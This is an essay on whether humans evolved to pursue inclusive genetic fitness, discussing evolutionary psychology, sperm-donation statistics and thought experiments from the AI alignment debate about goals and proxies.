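Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, also argue that no brain could compare all the possible sequences of actions open to it. If someone chooses among only 100 actions each minute, there are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six, and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. Nearly all of them are useless or fatal. Mechanisms that work in practice are specialised. A frog can have a simple insect detector in its eye because insects share features that most other objects lack. Eating a berry, running from a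 leopard and comforting a child can all raise fitness, but they share no visible feature that a fitness detector could respond to.

Organisms are therefore "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers", as Cosmides and Tooby (1995) put it in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*. On this view, if Susan salts her eggs, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how that mechanism helped when salt was hard to find, rather than how the salt increases her fitness.

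I find the argument about delayed results convincing, but the claims of impossibility go too far. Ancestral humans only needed to do reasonably well in the environments they met, where many cues were reliable, not to maximise fitness in every possible environment. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* also says that goals such as "have as many offspring as possible" are probably impossible to build into any computing system. That can't be true of the goal itself, because a person can sincerely want as many children as possible. It is far more plausible that a mind with *only* this goal, and no inherited likes or dislikes to guide it, would do badly.

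Some of the evidence against general-purpose mechanisms is also out of date. Tooby and Cosmides relied heavily on the failure of general-purpose learning models to master grammar, including the past tense of English verbs. Language models have since learned grammar without any machinery designed for it, although from far more text than a child ever hears. Similarly, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess, a search method and a reward for winning, and became stronger than any human, but it first played tens of millions of games against itself. A person trying to learn how to have grandchildren by the same method would have only one lifetime to learn from, and would probably die before the final number of grandchildren was known.

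### The Darwinian anthropologists

Dunbar's allies included anthropologists who measured whether people's customs raised their reproductive success. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that people can read their social surroundings, work out "with reasonable certainty" which behaviour will maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. Paul Turke and Richard Alexander defended a more careful version. According to their opponents, they held that humans evolved consciousness, and especially the ability to imagine social situations in advance, because culture kept presenting them with new situations that an inherited list of responses to old cues could not handle. Turke thought this ability, though not perfectly general, was general enough to make modern behaviour largely fitness-maximising.

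Turke pointed to field studies. John and Stamati Crook collected records of births in Tibetan families, including some in which a woman had several husbands. They concluded that this practice, called polyandry, raised fitness under certain conditions. Napoleon Chagnon found that, among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed someone had more children on average than other men of the same age.

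Symons replied that we can learn almost nothing about the mind from such correlations. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study human vision by counting their children. He added that the conditions said to favour Tibetan polyandry, such as farm estates, monasteries and taxes, are too recent to have shaped an evolved response.

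That last point partly supports Turke. If families do adjust their marriages to estates and taxes in ways that increase their fitness, they must be doing something more flexible than reacting to ancient cues. But the flexibility could come from planning for ordinary ends, such as keeping the family farm in one piece. Tooby and Cosmides accept that humans evolved a powerful ability to plan, but they disagree with Turke about what the plans are for.

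Symons's case of the Efe, who hunt and gather in the Ituri Forest in central Africa, suggests that people can plan for other ends even when doing so reduces their fitness. About half of Efe men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which had only recently reached them, and smoking badly damaged their health. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. People who used their intelligence mainly to increase their fitness should have noticed some of this. One bad habit doesn't refute Turke's claim about behaviour in general, but it is what we would expect if people plan to get what they like.

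The two camps were closer about what people want. According to Symons, the anthropologists strongly denied that people consciously strive to maximise their fitness, and argued that people maximise it better when they are unaware of doing so. William Irons, one of the anthropologists, wrote that evolution had made people consciously strive for "intermediate goals", such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. So even if Turke was correct about behaviour, ancestral humans needn't have had fitness as a goal.

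### Why not grandchildren?

In an online discussion, one participant argued that evolution couldn't have given humans a desire for inclusive genetic fitness because no human brain contained that concept for selection to strengthen. I think the best reply came from a commenter who said that our ancestors did understand grandchildren, and that counting grandchildren approximates fitness far better than feelings about food, sex, comfort and status do. If the missing concept were the main obstacle, people should have evolved to plan directly for as many grandchildren as possible.

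The commenter had plainly not evolved this way. Imagining a couple of grandchildren felt a little nicer to the commenter than imagining none, but imagining a hundred felt worse, and the desire to read books affected the commenter's daily life far more than any thought of grandchildren. The commenter claimed that someone with a grandchild counter in place of all these motives would have higher fitness today, and probably would have had higher fitness in the ancestral environment too.

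The other participant answered that grandchildren are still a proxy, and that evolution may have given people some desire for them. That would explain a mild interest in grandchildren, but not why the desire isn't stronger.

One possible explanation is the difficulty of planning. A twenty-year-old would have to predict how her choices would affect grandchildren who might be born twenty years later. This takes time and attention, and small errors multiply. For the desire to spread, people who had it would also have needed to act on their plans and do better as a result, rather than deliberate too long and die. The argument about delayed results applies to grandchildren almost as strongly as to fitness itself. However, people could make some large decisions sensibly without waiting for the results, since anyone could see that children need food and protection.

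Competing needs are a weaker explanation. A planner who cared only about grandchildren would still look for food and shelter as a means to that end, as Yudkowsky says of his ideal fitness-seeker. But small children need to eat long before they understand what a grandchild is, so they must have some desires that don't depend on planning. Selection could have added an overriding desire for grandchildren later in life, as it added sexual desire at puberty, but the earlier desires would still have competed with it.

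A strong extra desire for descendants might have changed ancestral humans' behaviour only slightly, and selection is weak where behaviour hardly differs. Without reliable contraception, people who liked sex and felt tenderly towards babies usually had children whether or not they planned to. The limit was often how many children they could keep alive, and affection, fear and hunger already pushed them to do that. Wanting a hundred grandchildren would also have made little difference, since very few people had the chance to have that many. The desire became much more useful when people could easily separate sex from having children, which is very recent.

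Finally, a genome may be unable to specify the goal. It can link pleasure to sugar fairly directly, because taste receptors develop similarly in everyone. A concept such as "grandchild" forms during life, in a brain whose fine details differ from person to person, so there may be no simple genetic change that makes someone care more about grandchildren.

Tooby and Cosmides describe ways round this obstacle. A newly hatched goose learns to recognise its mother by a rule like "the first large moving thing that stays close by", so no gene has to describe her appearance. A human infant may identify its mother as the woman who feeds and looks after it. In principle, another rule could pick out grandchildren as the babies of the babies one has raised. That rule could go wrong, as other cues do when a hen hatches duck eggs and raises the ducklings, but it would still be a rule about descendants.

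The reply therefore refutes the view that the missing concept explains everything. It is a weaker objection to Tooby and Cosmides, who would expect a mind with many specific feelings to do better than one that calculates fitness or counts grandchildren. Nobody can check the commenter's claim that a mind that counted grandchildren would have done better in the past. I suspect it would have done worse in a world of small bands, dangerous animals and no contraceptives.

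### Status as an abstract goal

Eli Tyre, another writer on alignment, used to believe that evolution could only make people want things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar or the sight of an attractive body. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he offers social status as a counterexample. Status depends on money in one group, learning in another and success in war in a third, but people still recognise it. Some spend decades pursuing it through careers that no ancestral human could have imagined. People also seek prestige on internet forums, where they never see each other's faces.

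Tyre contrasts this with men's sexual preferences. A man who finds a woman attractive usually still does after learning that she is infertile, so his attraction seems to respond to visible signs of fertility rather than to fertility itself. Tyre couldn't list similar visible signs that people want instead of status itself.

The post drew many objections, and Tyre later called it badly written and restated its point more narrowly. He accepts that evolution did not give humans inclusive fitness as a goal, and he doesn't claim that the example of status shows AI alignment is easy. He claims only that evolution can sometimes make an animal use all its intelligence to pursue something abstract over many years, so abstractness alone can't explain why people don't pursue fitness.

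Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI safety and the brain, suggested how this might happen. He proposes that a person's brain produces a reward when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good while thinking about or interacting with that person. Faces and voices trigger this reward at first, and similar situations, including messages from strangers online, come to trigger it later. Byrnes thinks this mechanism works for certain social goals but not for just any concept. That seems plausible, because other people's approval gives frequent feedback from infancy onwards. Fitness itself gives no feedback, and a grandchild's smile can give it only after the grandchild is born.

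Another objection is that we may be defining status as whatever people turned out to want. One commenter learned that grooming is a sign of status in some primates, but this gave him no new desire to be groomed. If humans had evolved slightly different social desires, we would have called the objects of those desires "status" and concluded that people pursue it accurately. Tyre raised this possibility himself. Inclusive fitness is defined independently of what people want, so their desires can fail to match it, which may not be true of status.

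A further commenter separated four things that Tyre's example runs together:

- wanting something that one understands through a model of the world and not only through the senses
- making long-term plans to get it
- having all one's motives in some area serve a single purpose
- having a goal that exactly matches a target defined on other grounds

Status-seeking often involves the abstract motive and the long-term plans. So does wanting a family, since people plan for years to have children. But most people have a loose collection of desires related to status, and nobody has defined status precisely enough to tell whether those desires match it exactly. A fitness-aligned human would need all four. Tyre's example therefore makes a strong desire for descendants seem more possible than the evolutionary psychologists allowed, but it gives little reason to think selection could have produced a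 desire for inclusive fitness in particular.

Tyre suggests that, in the ancestral environment, a person of normal intelligence with a sex drive and a desire for status may have left more descendants than an equally intelligent person who tried to maximise inclusive fitness. This could explain why humans evolved to want status and not inclusive fitness. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that status was easier for a genome to specify.

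### A god who wants fitness-seekers

Peter Barnett, an alignment researcher, tackles the problem from the other end by asking how one might produce humans who do care about IGF. He imagines a god who is all-powerful but no cleverer than people today. It can kill people or clone them, but it doesn't know which changes to a brain or a genome would create the right goal. It wants humans who are as intelligent as we are and who care about IGF above everything else, for its own sake. (Barnett is clear that none of his proposals would be a good thing to do.)

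The god could begin by punishing people for pursuing proxies that no longer serve fitness, for example by making anyone who uses a condom permanently infertile. Barnett points out that contraception already carries such a penalty, since people who use it tend to have fewer children. A harsher penalty might select for people who dislike condoms, but it wouldn't make them care about fitness. It also wouldn't deter everyone, since some people choose vasectomies.

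His objection is persuasive because selection acts on what people do. Someone who hates condoms and someone who wants descendants both avoid condoms, so both escape the penalty. They will act differently when a new contraceptive appears, and the god will have to repeat the process for that one.

Barnett next considers culture. The god could get everyone to learn genetics as a child, perhaps as part of a religion, and to care about other people in proportion to the genes they share. Barnett expects this to work for a while and then drift, as religions do. Some people would think about ethics and find no reason to care about IGF. Others might reason that all living things have a common ancestor and decide to increase the number of living things in general. Many would have been seeking approval all along, and would lose interest if they moved to a society that disapproved. The god could identify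 the true believers by moving people to such a society, but couldn't ensure that their children would believe too.

I think this proposal works better than Barnett suggests. He wants a goal that survives any amount of reflection and social change, which is a lot to ask. Most people's political and religious commitments would fail the same test, but we still say that people hold them. If the true believers really organised their lives around IGF, then humans with ordinary brains can have it as a goal. The drift shows that the goal is hard to maintain across a whole population for many generations.

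Another proposal is to breed an innate sense of which acts of sex will produce children. Before each act, the god asks the people involved whether it will lead to a child. It clones some of those who answer correctly and kills some of those who don't. People might give up sex out of fear, so Barnett lets the god use time travel to prevent this. After many generations, once people have this sense, the god selects for people who have sex only when it will lead to children.

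Barnett says that this would produce people who value reproductive sex, not IGF. He is right, because the procedure never tests whether they look after the child or help a sister raise hers. He doesn't mention that even on the most fertile day of a woman's cycle, most acts of sex don't lead to pregnancy, and that when one does, conception can happen days later. Even the best possible sense could therefore only estimate the probability of pregnancy. So this god runs into the problem that Tooby and Cosmides described, even though it asks about a result only nine months away.

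Barnett's last proposal is the most promising. The god would breed people with an empty slot in their motives, which the concept of IGF would fill when they learned it. He compares this to how babies don't know what men and women are, but learn, and usually grow up attracted to one or the other. To create the slot, the god would set up a society in which people found understanding IGF and acting on it extremely attractive in a partner. The god would have to force the first few generations to behave this way, and Barnett guesses that the process might take tens to thousands of generations.

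He accepts that this might work, but worries that people would pursue IGF only for the status and sex it brought them, and would stop if they could get these some other way. This is a good reason for doubt, because such people would behave just like those who cared about IGF itself as long as society rewarded both. But the god could keep arranging situations in which serving IGF brought no status or sex, and favour the people who served it anyway. This would never prove that their motives were pure, but it would give an advantage to those who cared about IGF itself. Barnett concludes only that the task seems difficult, and his arguments support that better than the claim that it can't be done.

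No such god supervised human evolution. Ancestral humans had no concept of IGF to learn, so nobody could gain an advantage by being ready to care about it.

### Whether lacking the goal was a failure

Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so it seems wrong to say they failed to want it, at least if "failure" means falling short of something they could have done. It would be like saying that medieval doctors failed to prescribe penicillin. Alignment writers often make only the weaker claim that selection had one criterion and the resulting minds pursue other things, which is true of humans whether or not they could have turned out differently. But the reason for the mismatch matters if we want to learn from it, because minds that never had a concept are a poor guide to minds that do.

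Symons objects even to Turke's milder description of some maladaptive modern behaviour as potentially "off track". He answers that a hand with six fingers is off track because human development normally produces five. But maximising fitness, he argues, is not part of the human design, and there was no designer who wanted it to be, so behaviour that fails to maximise fitness is not off track.

This answer is a little too easy, because our ancestors could have wanted grandchildren above everything else and apparently didn't. But if Tyre's guess about status-seekers is correct, and something similar holds for people who liked sex and loved their babies, then people who planned single-mindedly for descendants would have had fewer of them. In that case, selection worked against that goal, and ancestral humans had higher inclusive fitness because they didn't have the goal.

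## What would a fitness-aligned human do?

A fitness-aligned human is someone whose final goal is their own inclusive fitness. Even if evolution never produced one, we can work out how such a person would live today. Much of their life would look ordinary, because having and raising children takes health, money and friends. It would differ where an action leads to many more offspring but offers little of what people usually enjoy. Sperm donation is the standard example, since it produces children without sex, romance or family life.

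### Gwern's challenge

In 2023 the essayist Gwern replied to Sotala's argument about moths with the example of serial sperm donors. Some have hundreds of children, and they seem unusual only in their urge to have many. Gwern argued that any male reader could look this up in seconds and do the same, raising his fitness by much more than 10,000% while giving up almost nothing, but noted that readers went on reading instead of becoming donors.

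Ignorance can't excuse them, on Gwern's account, because people can predict the results of an action they have only read about. They don't have to be rewarded for donating first, or wait for selection to give them a taste for it. (Gwern expected that it would, if sperm banks lasted for enough millennia.)

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas a population that wanted genetic fitness would pay the banks.

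Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them, and that this is enough to explain why people don't. Saying that people have "diverged" suggests that our ancestors used to donate and were then distracted from it.

Sotala's answer explains why men have no urge to donate sperm. But a man who wanted fitness wouldn't need an urge, because he would donate once he saw that donating would increase his fitness. So the example is good evidence that people don't have fitness as a goal, and Sotala's point is about why they don't.

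### What donating is worth

For a man with two children, a 10,000% increase means 200 more. If he has 500 more as a donor, the increase is 25,000%. On average, the first two children carry one copy of a given allele from their father between them, and the other 500 carry 250. If the donor's children have families of normal size, that ratio of 250 to 1 will on average be the same after ten generations as after one.

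Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness subtracts the offspring a person has because of others' help. This doesn't obviously exclude a sperm donor's children, even though other people raise them. An allele that made men donate sperm would spread through those children, and inclusive fitness is meant to track such effects.

Most men couldn't get close to 500, however. The European Sperm Bank accepts only 3–5% of applicants, according to CNE.news' *EU states push for cap on cross border sperm donation*. Gwern's essay *The Morality of Sperm Donation* cites an estimate by the director of Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, that an average donor there has about 25 children. A 5% chance of 25 children is 1.25 expected children, a gain of about 60% for a father of two.

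Donating sperm also takes time and effort. American banks typically ask for one or two samples a week for six months to a year, with two or three days of abstinence before each. Men can avoid the banks by offering sperm online, but this usually produces few children. Freeman, Jadva and colleagues (2016), in *Online sperm donation*, surveyed 383 men registered as donors on a British website. Only 70 had conceived a child through it, for a total of 153 children, or 0.4 per man surveyed.

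So 10,000% is the gain for an unusually suitable and persistent man, and Gwern's typical reader could expect far less. The challenge still works with the lower figure, because someone who cared only about fitness would fill in a form for an expected 1.25 children, and almost nobody does.

### Why all men can't gain at once

Every child has one genetic father, which fixes the average for men as a whole:

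average children per man = number of births ÷ number of men

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have 2,000 children, so the men average two each. If one man fathers 500 of the children, the other 999 men average about 1.5. If four men father 500 each, the other 996 have none. If all 1,000 men try equally hard to become sperm donors, they still average two each and have wasted a lot of effort.

Demand for donor sperm is also small. Swissinfo's *When sperm crosses borders, national safeguards fall short* reports that Switzerland had 111 births from donor sperm and 935 registered donors in 2024, or about one birth for every eight donors. If a million more Swiss men registered and the number of births stayed the same, there would be about one birth for every 9,000 donors.

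In a population of fitness-aligned men, donors would therefore have to pay. Raising a child in a middle-class American family can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If an extra child at home costs a man $300,000, he should be willing to pay a stranger almost that much to have and raise one for him, and other men would bid against him until paying a stranger cost about as much as raising the child at home. Some women would have more children if men paid them this well, so the number of births might rise.

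This doesn't undermine Gwern's challenge, which was to individual readers in the present world. A British clinic pays donors up to £45 a visit because so few men want to donate. If men wanted fitness, they would bid against each other for the chance. Sperm banks do ask a lot of the few men they accept, and those men might not put up with it unpaid, but a fitness-aligned donor would need no compensation for doing what he most wanted.

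### Eggs, surrogates and brothers

A fitness-aligned woman would find this harder. Egg donation involves weeks of hormone injections and a medical procedure to remove the eggs. American clinics pay more than $5,000 for a six-week cycle, and a woman can go through up to three cycles a year. If six cycles each led to two births, she would have 12 more children. For a mother of two, that is a 600% gain, still far less than the most successful male donors achieve.

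With enough money, she could also pay surrogates to carry embryos made from her eggs. In the United States this often costs well over $100,000 per birth. A man could hire surrogates too, so beyond the donations that sperm banks and fertility clinics will accept, the number of children either can have depends mostly on wealth.

Her best option might be to persuade her brother to become a sperm donor. His children count for half as much as her own, so if he had 500 by donating, they would be worth 250 of hers, about twenty times the 12 she would have by donating eggs. One commenter on Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* pointed out that women who want excellent children don't usually ask their male relatives to donate sperm, though it would be far more effective.

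A fitness-aligned man would also use Hamilton's rule to decide what to spend on relatives. Suppose a surrogate birth costs $150,000, and his sister, who can't afford fertility treatment, could have a child for $30,000. Her child counts half as much as his own, so her treatment costs $60,000 for the equivalent of one child of his own, and he would pay for it before he paid a surrogate. He would pay nothing for the same sister's hip replacement thirty years later, unless she was helping to bring up the family's children or the rest of the family would think badly of him for refusing.

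### Men with a hundred children or more

Limits on sperm donors are national and easy to get round. According to a July 2026 survey by the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), Cyprus and Malta allow one child per donor and France allows ten. Other countries limit the number of families instead, to six in Belgium, ten in the United Kingdom, and 12 in Denmark and the Netherlands. There is no international limit. Some sperm banks set their own at up to 75 families, and others have none. ESHRE wants the European Union to introduce a limit of 50 families per donor and gradually lower it to 15 or fewer. The United States has only professional guidance.

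Clinics don't always follow the national rules. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reports that Belgian regulators have found 121 breaches of the six-family limit. Even within the law, a donor could have 20 children by donating to ten British families that have two each. diena.lt's *Šokiruojantys skaičiai* cites figures from the British regulator showing that 1,569 donors have at least 12 children each and that four have had 41 or more since 1991.

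Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, went much further. He donated sperm both privately and through several clinics, and has at least 550 children. In April 2023 a court in The Hague found that he had misled parents about how many children he already had, and ordered him to stop donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each violation. His lawyer told the court that Meijer wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise conceive. He is one of the best real candidates for a fitness-aligned human, because he kept donating long after one family's gratitude or one clinic's fee could explain it. But a man who enjoyed being needed by hundreds of families might have done the same.

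Cannell mentions men who commit felonies that carry long prison sentences to donate sperm, as evidence that some people do strongly pursue fitness. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, secretly used his own sperm on patients in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have since identified more than 90 of his children. His punishment doesn't fit Cannell's description very well, since he pleaded guilty in 2017 to two felony counts of obstructing justice, for lying to investigators, and received a one-year suspended sentence. No Indiana law at the time of the inseminations specifically prohibited a doctor from using his own sperm. According to court documents, Cline said he had used his own sperm about 50 times, when he had no other donor's, and thought he was helping women who badly wanted a baby.

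In the comments on *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, Gwern argued that doctors like Cline fall far short of maximising their fitness. None of those he had read about lobbied or bribed other doctors to use their sperm exclusively. None seems to have spent any noticeable part of a large income on having more children, although a few million dollars would have paid for a dozen surrogate births. Ordinary human incompetence could not be the reason, since they only had to write a cheque.

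At least one rich man has paid surrogates to bear him many children. In 2018 a Bangkok court gave Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese billionaire, sole parental rights over 13 children born to Thai surrogates. The co-founder of a surrogacy clinic said Shigeta had told her he wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for as long as he lived.

Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, wrote in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He had begun donating sperm about 15 years earlier, when a friend who couldn't have children asked him to, and the head of the clinic told him that it was his civic duty to donate more. A Moscow clinic has since offered women free fertility treatment with his sperm, which he pays for instead of being paid as a donor. But Durov has several billion dollars, and one billion would cover more than 6,000 surrogate births at $150,000 each. He has said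 that he will divide his fortune equally among his children.

### What donors say they want

Researchers have put the question to less famous donors too. Graham, Freeman and Jadva (2019), in *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating*, compared 168 donors at the London Sperm Bank with the 70 online donors who had conceived at least one child. The men rated possible motives from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). These were the median ratings:

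| Motive | Sperm bank donors | Online donors |
|---|---|---|
| Want to help others | 5 | 5 |
| To pass on my genes | 4 | 4 |
| To have children/procreate | 4 | 4 |
| Financial payment | 3 | 1 |

Passing on genes is therefore a common and fairly strong motive among men who donate. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, based on interviews with men whom Cryos had turned down, also found that they wanted to help others and to pass on their genes. In an Austrian survey, *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?*, passing on genes mattered more to people who were willing to donate than to people who had doubts, and more to men than to women. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that hardly anyone cares about genes may still be true of the population at large, but it looks less safe for donors. (The surveys didn't ask what the men meant by "genes", and many may have been thinking of family traits.)

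Donors may exaggerate their wish to help, since it is the most respectable answer, and only 29% of the men the London Sperm Bank contacted replied. Their behaviour is harder to exaggerate, and only four of the 168 sperm bank donors had ever donated elsewhere. Most of the online donors had, but each had between one and ten children through the website.

ESHRE cites a 2020 survey of 233 active sperm donors in Denmark and the United States. Almost half were comfortable with having more than 100 offspring or thought the number didn't matter, while about a fifth wanted a limit of ten or fewer. A fitness-aligned donor would want no limit on his own offspring and a very strict limit on every other man's.

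### Having descendants, wanting them, and wanting fitness

A man can have many descendants without wanting any. In *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors*, a former donor recalls that the money and convenience attracted him, and that he could deliver his sample and not think about it again. A sperm bank told a donor in Texas that five children would be a safe estimate, and he later learned that some donors had dozens. Another Danish donor has at least 197 children and unknowingly passed a cancer-causing mutation to some of them. A biologist counting offspring would give all these men high fitness, whatever their motives.

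People who want descendants are also common. In *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that some people make every major decision with the number and quality of their future children in mind. They choose partners who are healthy and likely to be good parents, and they give up careers that would leave no time for a family.

Tekofsky withdrew the essay after readers objected, and added "Deprecated" to its title. She explained that she had used "optimizer" in an everyday sense. We might say that a student who studies all week is optimising for grades, even if she spends one evening with her boyfriend. Her critics meant something stricter, which one of them described as an open-ended, creative search for further ways to greatly increase something. Parents may take an obvious chance to have another child, and they will certainly pull a child out of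 danger, but few try to think of strange new ways to multiply their descendants.

The best evidence in the discussion came from Tekofsky's first pregnancy, when she began to feel that she was part of an organism spanning several generations, whose needs came before her own. She took this as a sign that she was optimising for fitness. A commenter thought it was evidence against that, because someone who wanted inclusive fitness would already have cared in the same way about her cousins, at about one-eighth strength, and about their children at one-sixteenth. A feeling that begins in pregnancy looks like a mother's love for her child, which evolved because it served fitness but isn't a desire for fitness.

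Pregnancy would shift a fitness-aligned woman's attention toward children, since any expectant mother has new reasons to think about them. But she would be applying a concern she already had to a new relative, whereas Tekofsky describes acquiring a new concern.

Another commenter suggested asking parents who want large families whether they would make their children less happy, less intelligent or less stable if this led to more grandchildren. A fitness-aligned parent would be tempted. Most parents, including those who want ten children, would be horrified because they want their children to have good lives. They might reply that happy children start more families, but then they should be willing to change their minds if this turned out to be false.

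Cannell and TekhneMakre disagreed about Elon Musk along similar lines in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Cannell pointed out that Musk, who has more than a dozen children, is heading for very high fitness without seeming to aim at it consciously. TekhneMakre counted the most prolific donors, Cline, and women who freely choose to have a dozen children as probably trying to increase their fitness, and thought Genghis Khan was the best-known candidate. He excluded Musk, arguing that a man with those resources who was really trying could donate sperm on a huge scale. This test of motives is sensible, but TekhneMakre should have applied it more evenly, since it also implies that a woman who has a dozen children but never considers egg donation wants a big family rather than high fitness.

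### Soares's tests of motive

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares proposes some thought experiments to test whether we want fitness for its own sake. In one, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does everything this enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module works by calculation and sees further ahead. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the surgeon will make you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. A fitness-aligned person would accept at once, but Soares would refuse and expects that you would too.

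In a harsher version, someone kills you and uses your atoms to build a machine that promotes your inclusive genetic fitness as effectively as those atoms can. To a fitness-aligned person, this should sound like nearly the best offer anyone could make. Fear of death can't be the only reason for turning it down, because Soares says he would gladly accept if the machine promoted what he himself would value after full reflection. (He admits that he would also expect it to bring him back before long.)

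Tekofsky objected that the first offer is vague and frightening, and that anyone sensible would distrust the surgeon. She also thought that enjoying beautiful things helps people regulate their moods, which is good for fitness. So in her version of the test, a genie has found your perfect partner, who will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. She expected that most single people would still want to meet this person. She also imagined pills that make healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting, and thought most people would take them.

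People would probably accept both the food pill and the genie's offer, but not for the sake of fitness. One commenter said he would take the pill because he was trying to lose weight and wanted a longer and more pleasant life, and that the chance of having more children hadn't crossed his mind. The genie's offer appeals to anyone who wants love. We can't tell from these tests whether people want fitness, because both also offer other things people want. Soares's test is strange but better, because the surgeon offers only fitness.

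A more awkward objection is that refusing may itself be adaptive. People would frighten away partners and friends if they announced that they would give up all enjoyment of beauty, or agree to be killed, to spread their genes. Someone who secretly wanted fitness would therefore say no. The commenter who raised this concluded that we can't learn what an intelligent being is pursuing by asking what it would do in imaginary situations. Another replied that we can at least ask ourselves in private. The first answered that people are poor liars, so those who wanted fitness would do better to deceive themselves as well.

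This is a fair criticism of interviews, and perhaps of introspection. But if the theory predicts a refusal whether or not people want fitness, then refusals can't support it either. The theory is also hard to reconcile with what people do. A man can donate sperm without telling his friends. Even if some women refused to date him because of it and he never had a family, 25 donor children would still give him much higher fitness than a typical family would. If fitness were his hidden goal, he should donate, because he can do so and still keep the goal hidden.

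### Cannell and the 20-watt brain

Cannell thinks people like Soares have the wrong idea of what a creature optimising for fitness would look like. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. It can't calculate the effect of every action on its descendants, and an animal that tried would fail. The best brain for producing descendants on that much power would therefore rely on a large and complicated set of proxies, many of them unconscious. On this view, people who chase food, friends and sex may be optimising for fitness as well as 20 watts allow.

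This is close to Tooby and Cosmides's argument about specialised mechanisms, and it is convincing for everyday behaviour. A fitness-aligned human wouldn't need to work out the reproductive value of each meal. We can't conclude that someone lacks a goal just because he relies on habits and rules of thumb.

But relying on proxies because calculation is difficult is different from caring about the proxies themselves. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so it uses proxies such as counting the pieces on each side. When it finds a forced checkmate, though, it will sacrifice its queen if the checkmate requires it, even though this worsens its piece count.

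Sperm donation gives people a similar opportunity. A man who can plan a career or compare mortgages can see that 25 children are more than two, and he can find a clinic. One of Tekofsky's commenters made the same point, adding that such calculations may well have been too demanding in the ancestral environment. The brain's limits can therefore explain why humans evolved to want proxies for fitness, but not why a modern man who has read about sperm banks, has time to spare and meets the requirements still doesn't apply, unless he wants something other than fitness.

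Cannell might answer that a well-designed bounded optimiser needn't contain an explicit goal, and that we should judge it by how well its proxies perform overall. "Optimising for fitness" then describes how well the brain's design works. A honeybee also optimises for fitness by that standard, although it doesn't want fitness. This usage is reasonable, but it doesn't make humans fitness-aligned in the sense of having fitness as a final goal.

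### Whether the portrait is coherent

A fitness-aligned human would be peculiar and often unpleasant, but the idea isn't contradictory. The goal clearly ranks most of the important choices in a life. A fitness-aligned man would have his genes screened so that his children were likely to survive and have children of their own, then apply to every sperm bank that might take him. He would also pay for his sister's fertility treatment. If the banks rejected him and accepted his brother, he would put his effort into helping his brother donate. People are already intelligent enough to do all of this. The goal would still be coherent if every man had it, even though they couldn't all succeed, just as every runner in a race can want to win.

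The details of this portrait are less definite because fitness itself is loosely defined. Suppose he must choose between a plan that will certainly give him 100 children and a gamble with a one-in-five chance of 600 and otherwise none. As with the steady and risky plants, the gamble has the higher average, at 120 children, but the safe plan is more likely to keep his line going. He would face similar questions about how many generations to look ahead, and perhaps one day about whether children without DNA count. Biology doesn't settle which answer is the true goal, so he would have to choose a definition or accept a rough one.

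These gaps are no worse than those in many goals that people have. Someone who wants to be rich may never have decided whether a guaranteed million is better than a one-in-five chance of six million, but we still don't doubt that he wants money. Either of the donor's plans would also give him far more children than a man who stays at home and raises two.

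## Have humans in fact fallen short of fitness?

Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 had an average of 1.7 children, and having more children would probably have left them with more descendants. Since they were born, the human population has more than quadrupled, and humans now outnumber chimpanzees by tens of thousands to one.

Whether humans have fallen short of fitness depends on the comparison. They have if we compare the number of children individuals have with the number that would leave the most descendants, but not if we compare the size of the human population with those of other apes. People on each side of the alignment debate have tended to use the comparison that supports their view.

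### Whether small families leave more descendants

A small family doesn't prove that the parents have low fitness. A child with fewer siblings gets more food and attention, and may be more likely to grow up and have children. If the effect is strong enough, parents who have three children could end up with more grandchildren than parents who have eight.

The ornithologist David Lack similarly proposed that birds evolved to lay the number of eggs that would produce the largest brood the parents could feed on average (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016, *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*). Biologists have tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. In some species, parents left with their original number raised the most survivors, but in others, parents with extra chicks raised more. Kestrels given extra chicks raised more young from that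 brood but were less likely to survive themselves, so they had fewer young over a lifetime.

Anthropologists can't move babies between families at random, so they have to compare existing families. In 1986 Nicholas Blurton Jones studied birth spacing among the !Kung, who hunted and gathered in the Kalahari Desert. Mothers usually had about four years between births. Blurton Jones found that children born after short gaps were much more likely to die, and argued that the usual spacing left a mother with about as many surviving children as she could manage. His argument requires short gaps to be very harmful. A woman who halved the gap would have about twice as many births, so she would end up with fewer surviving children only if each child's chance of surviving fell by more than half.

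Later studies didn't support the idea that hunter-gatherers limit their births for this reason. Researchers compared how many children women had with the share who survived, and didn't find the expected trade-off, even among the !Kung. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that both results could be correct. A short gap between births may harm a child because the mother usually stops breastfeeding when she becomes pregnant again, and this harm needn't depend on how many siblings the child has.

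Studies of farming populations have found that children in large families die more often. But in all except one, women with more births still had more surviving children, though sometimes each further birth added less.

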